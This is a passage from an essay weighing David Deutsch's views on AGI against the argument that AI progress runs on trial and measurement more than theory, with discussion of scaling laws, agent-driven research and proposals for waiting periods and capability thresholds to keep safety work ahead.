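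Deutsch would probably dislike a compulsory wait. He told Walker that bad actors won't obey a moratorium if breaking it would give them a military advantage. But when Patel asked about dangerous experiments on viruses, Deutsch agreed that it could be reasonable to do research on laboratory security first, and called this a problem of scheduling. A wait that exempts safety work is the same kind of scheduling. It would restrict what an AGI could work on, but governments restrict people too, for example by requiring doctors to qualify before they treat patients. The greater difficulty is that Deutsch compares making an AGI to raising a child, and 90 days is very little time for that, even if the AGI thinks fast.

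### If AI research needs little explanation

Even if Deutsch is right that AI doesn't explain anything, an intelligence explosion could still happen if AI research needs few explanations. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that modern AI has advanced mostly through trial and measurement. Researchers choose a benchmark, try many changes, and keep those that raise the score. He writes that careful testing substitutes for an understanding of the systems rather than following from it. Medical researchers can't work this way because they can't try thousands of treatments on patients just to see what happens.

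Scaling laws are a good example. These are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size, its training data or the computing that went into it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues found that the loss of a language model falls roughly in proportion to

1 / C^0.05

where C is the amount of computing, if nothing else limits the model. Ten times as much computing therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. Companies could use formulas like this to plan enormous training runs without knowing why the exponent is about 0.05. According to Nguyen, such laws hold over a very wide range of sizes, but AI has few theories that reach far beyond the cases they came from, as the theory of gravity does.

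Earlier AI programs that followed explicit rules had more theory behind them, and researchers could trace their every step, but they performed worse and failed outside carefully limited settings. Nguyen therefore thinks developers might reach AGI, in the AI companies' sense of the term, by arranging the right conditions, without first understanding intelligence. Deutsch says they must understand it first, but natural selection supports Nguyen's view because it produced human intelligence without any such understanding.

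Agents are well suited to this kind of research because they can propose a change, run it and read the score without needing to know why the change worked. TasteVal found that the best models already do this more efficiently than human experts on set problems, so the human limit on explanation might hardly slow them down.

How far such a search can go depends first on what researchers can measure. Nguyen suggests AI may still be poor at continual learning over long periods partly because there is no strong benchmark for it. Somebody has to work out what a missing ability consists of before agents can improve it, and when AI models designed tests, METR's staff found none of them useful.

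Scores can also mislead. Nguyen describes image classifiers that recognised cows more reliably on grass than on a beach, because they had partly learned to recognise the grass. An agent that selected the versions with the highest scores might keep this fault through every generation. Using many different tests would help, but small changes in the choice of tests can change which method scores best.

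Cost also limits the search for better training methods. If a method involves 20 choices with five options each, there are about 95 trillion combinations. Engineers therefore change a few things at a time in a method that already works, which makes it hard to reach a better method that needs many changes at once. A theory can make many trials unnecessary. In Nguyen's example, mathematicians studied infinitely wide networks and worked out how the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, changes as a network grows. Engineers can use such results to avoid searching for the best rate again at full size, where each trial is extremely expensive.

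Agents could probably improve software a lot through trial and measurement where they can test changes with little compute, such as making code faster. They seem likely to need theory sooner for changes that work only in very large models. If their search produced a system that could create explanations, that system could supply the theories, and progress would no longer be limited by what humans can explain.

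This is the most worrying possibility for safety. Nguyen argues that making AI more capable may need little theory, while alignment, making its aims serve its designers or humanity, needs a great deal. Developers can measure what a system does in a test, but they also need to know what it will never do in untested situations. If agents improve capabilities by measurement while safety work can't advance without explanations, developers will be less able to vouch for the safety of each new generation.

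The case for a waiting period is strongest here, because it would give people time to study a model before it helped build the next one. But a fixed number of days may be too short, since researchers have worked for years on double descent and still only partly understand it. Another of Amodei's proposals fits the problem better. Diario TI reports that he wants regulators to block models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match. He hasn't proposed specific levels. Regulators would also need a way to judge safety that didn't rely only on test scores, which would require some of the explanations that AI research has so far managed without.
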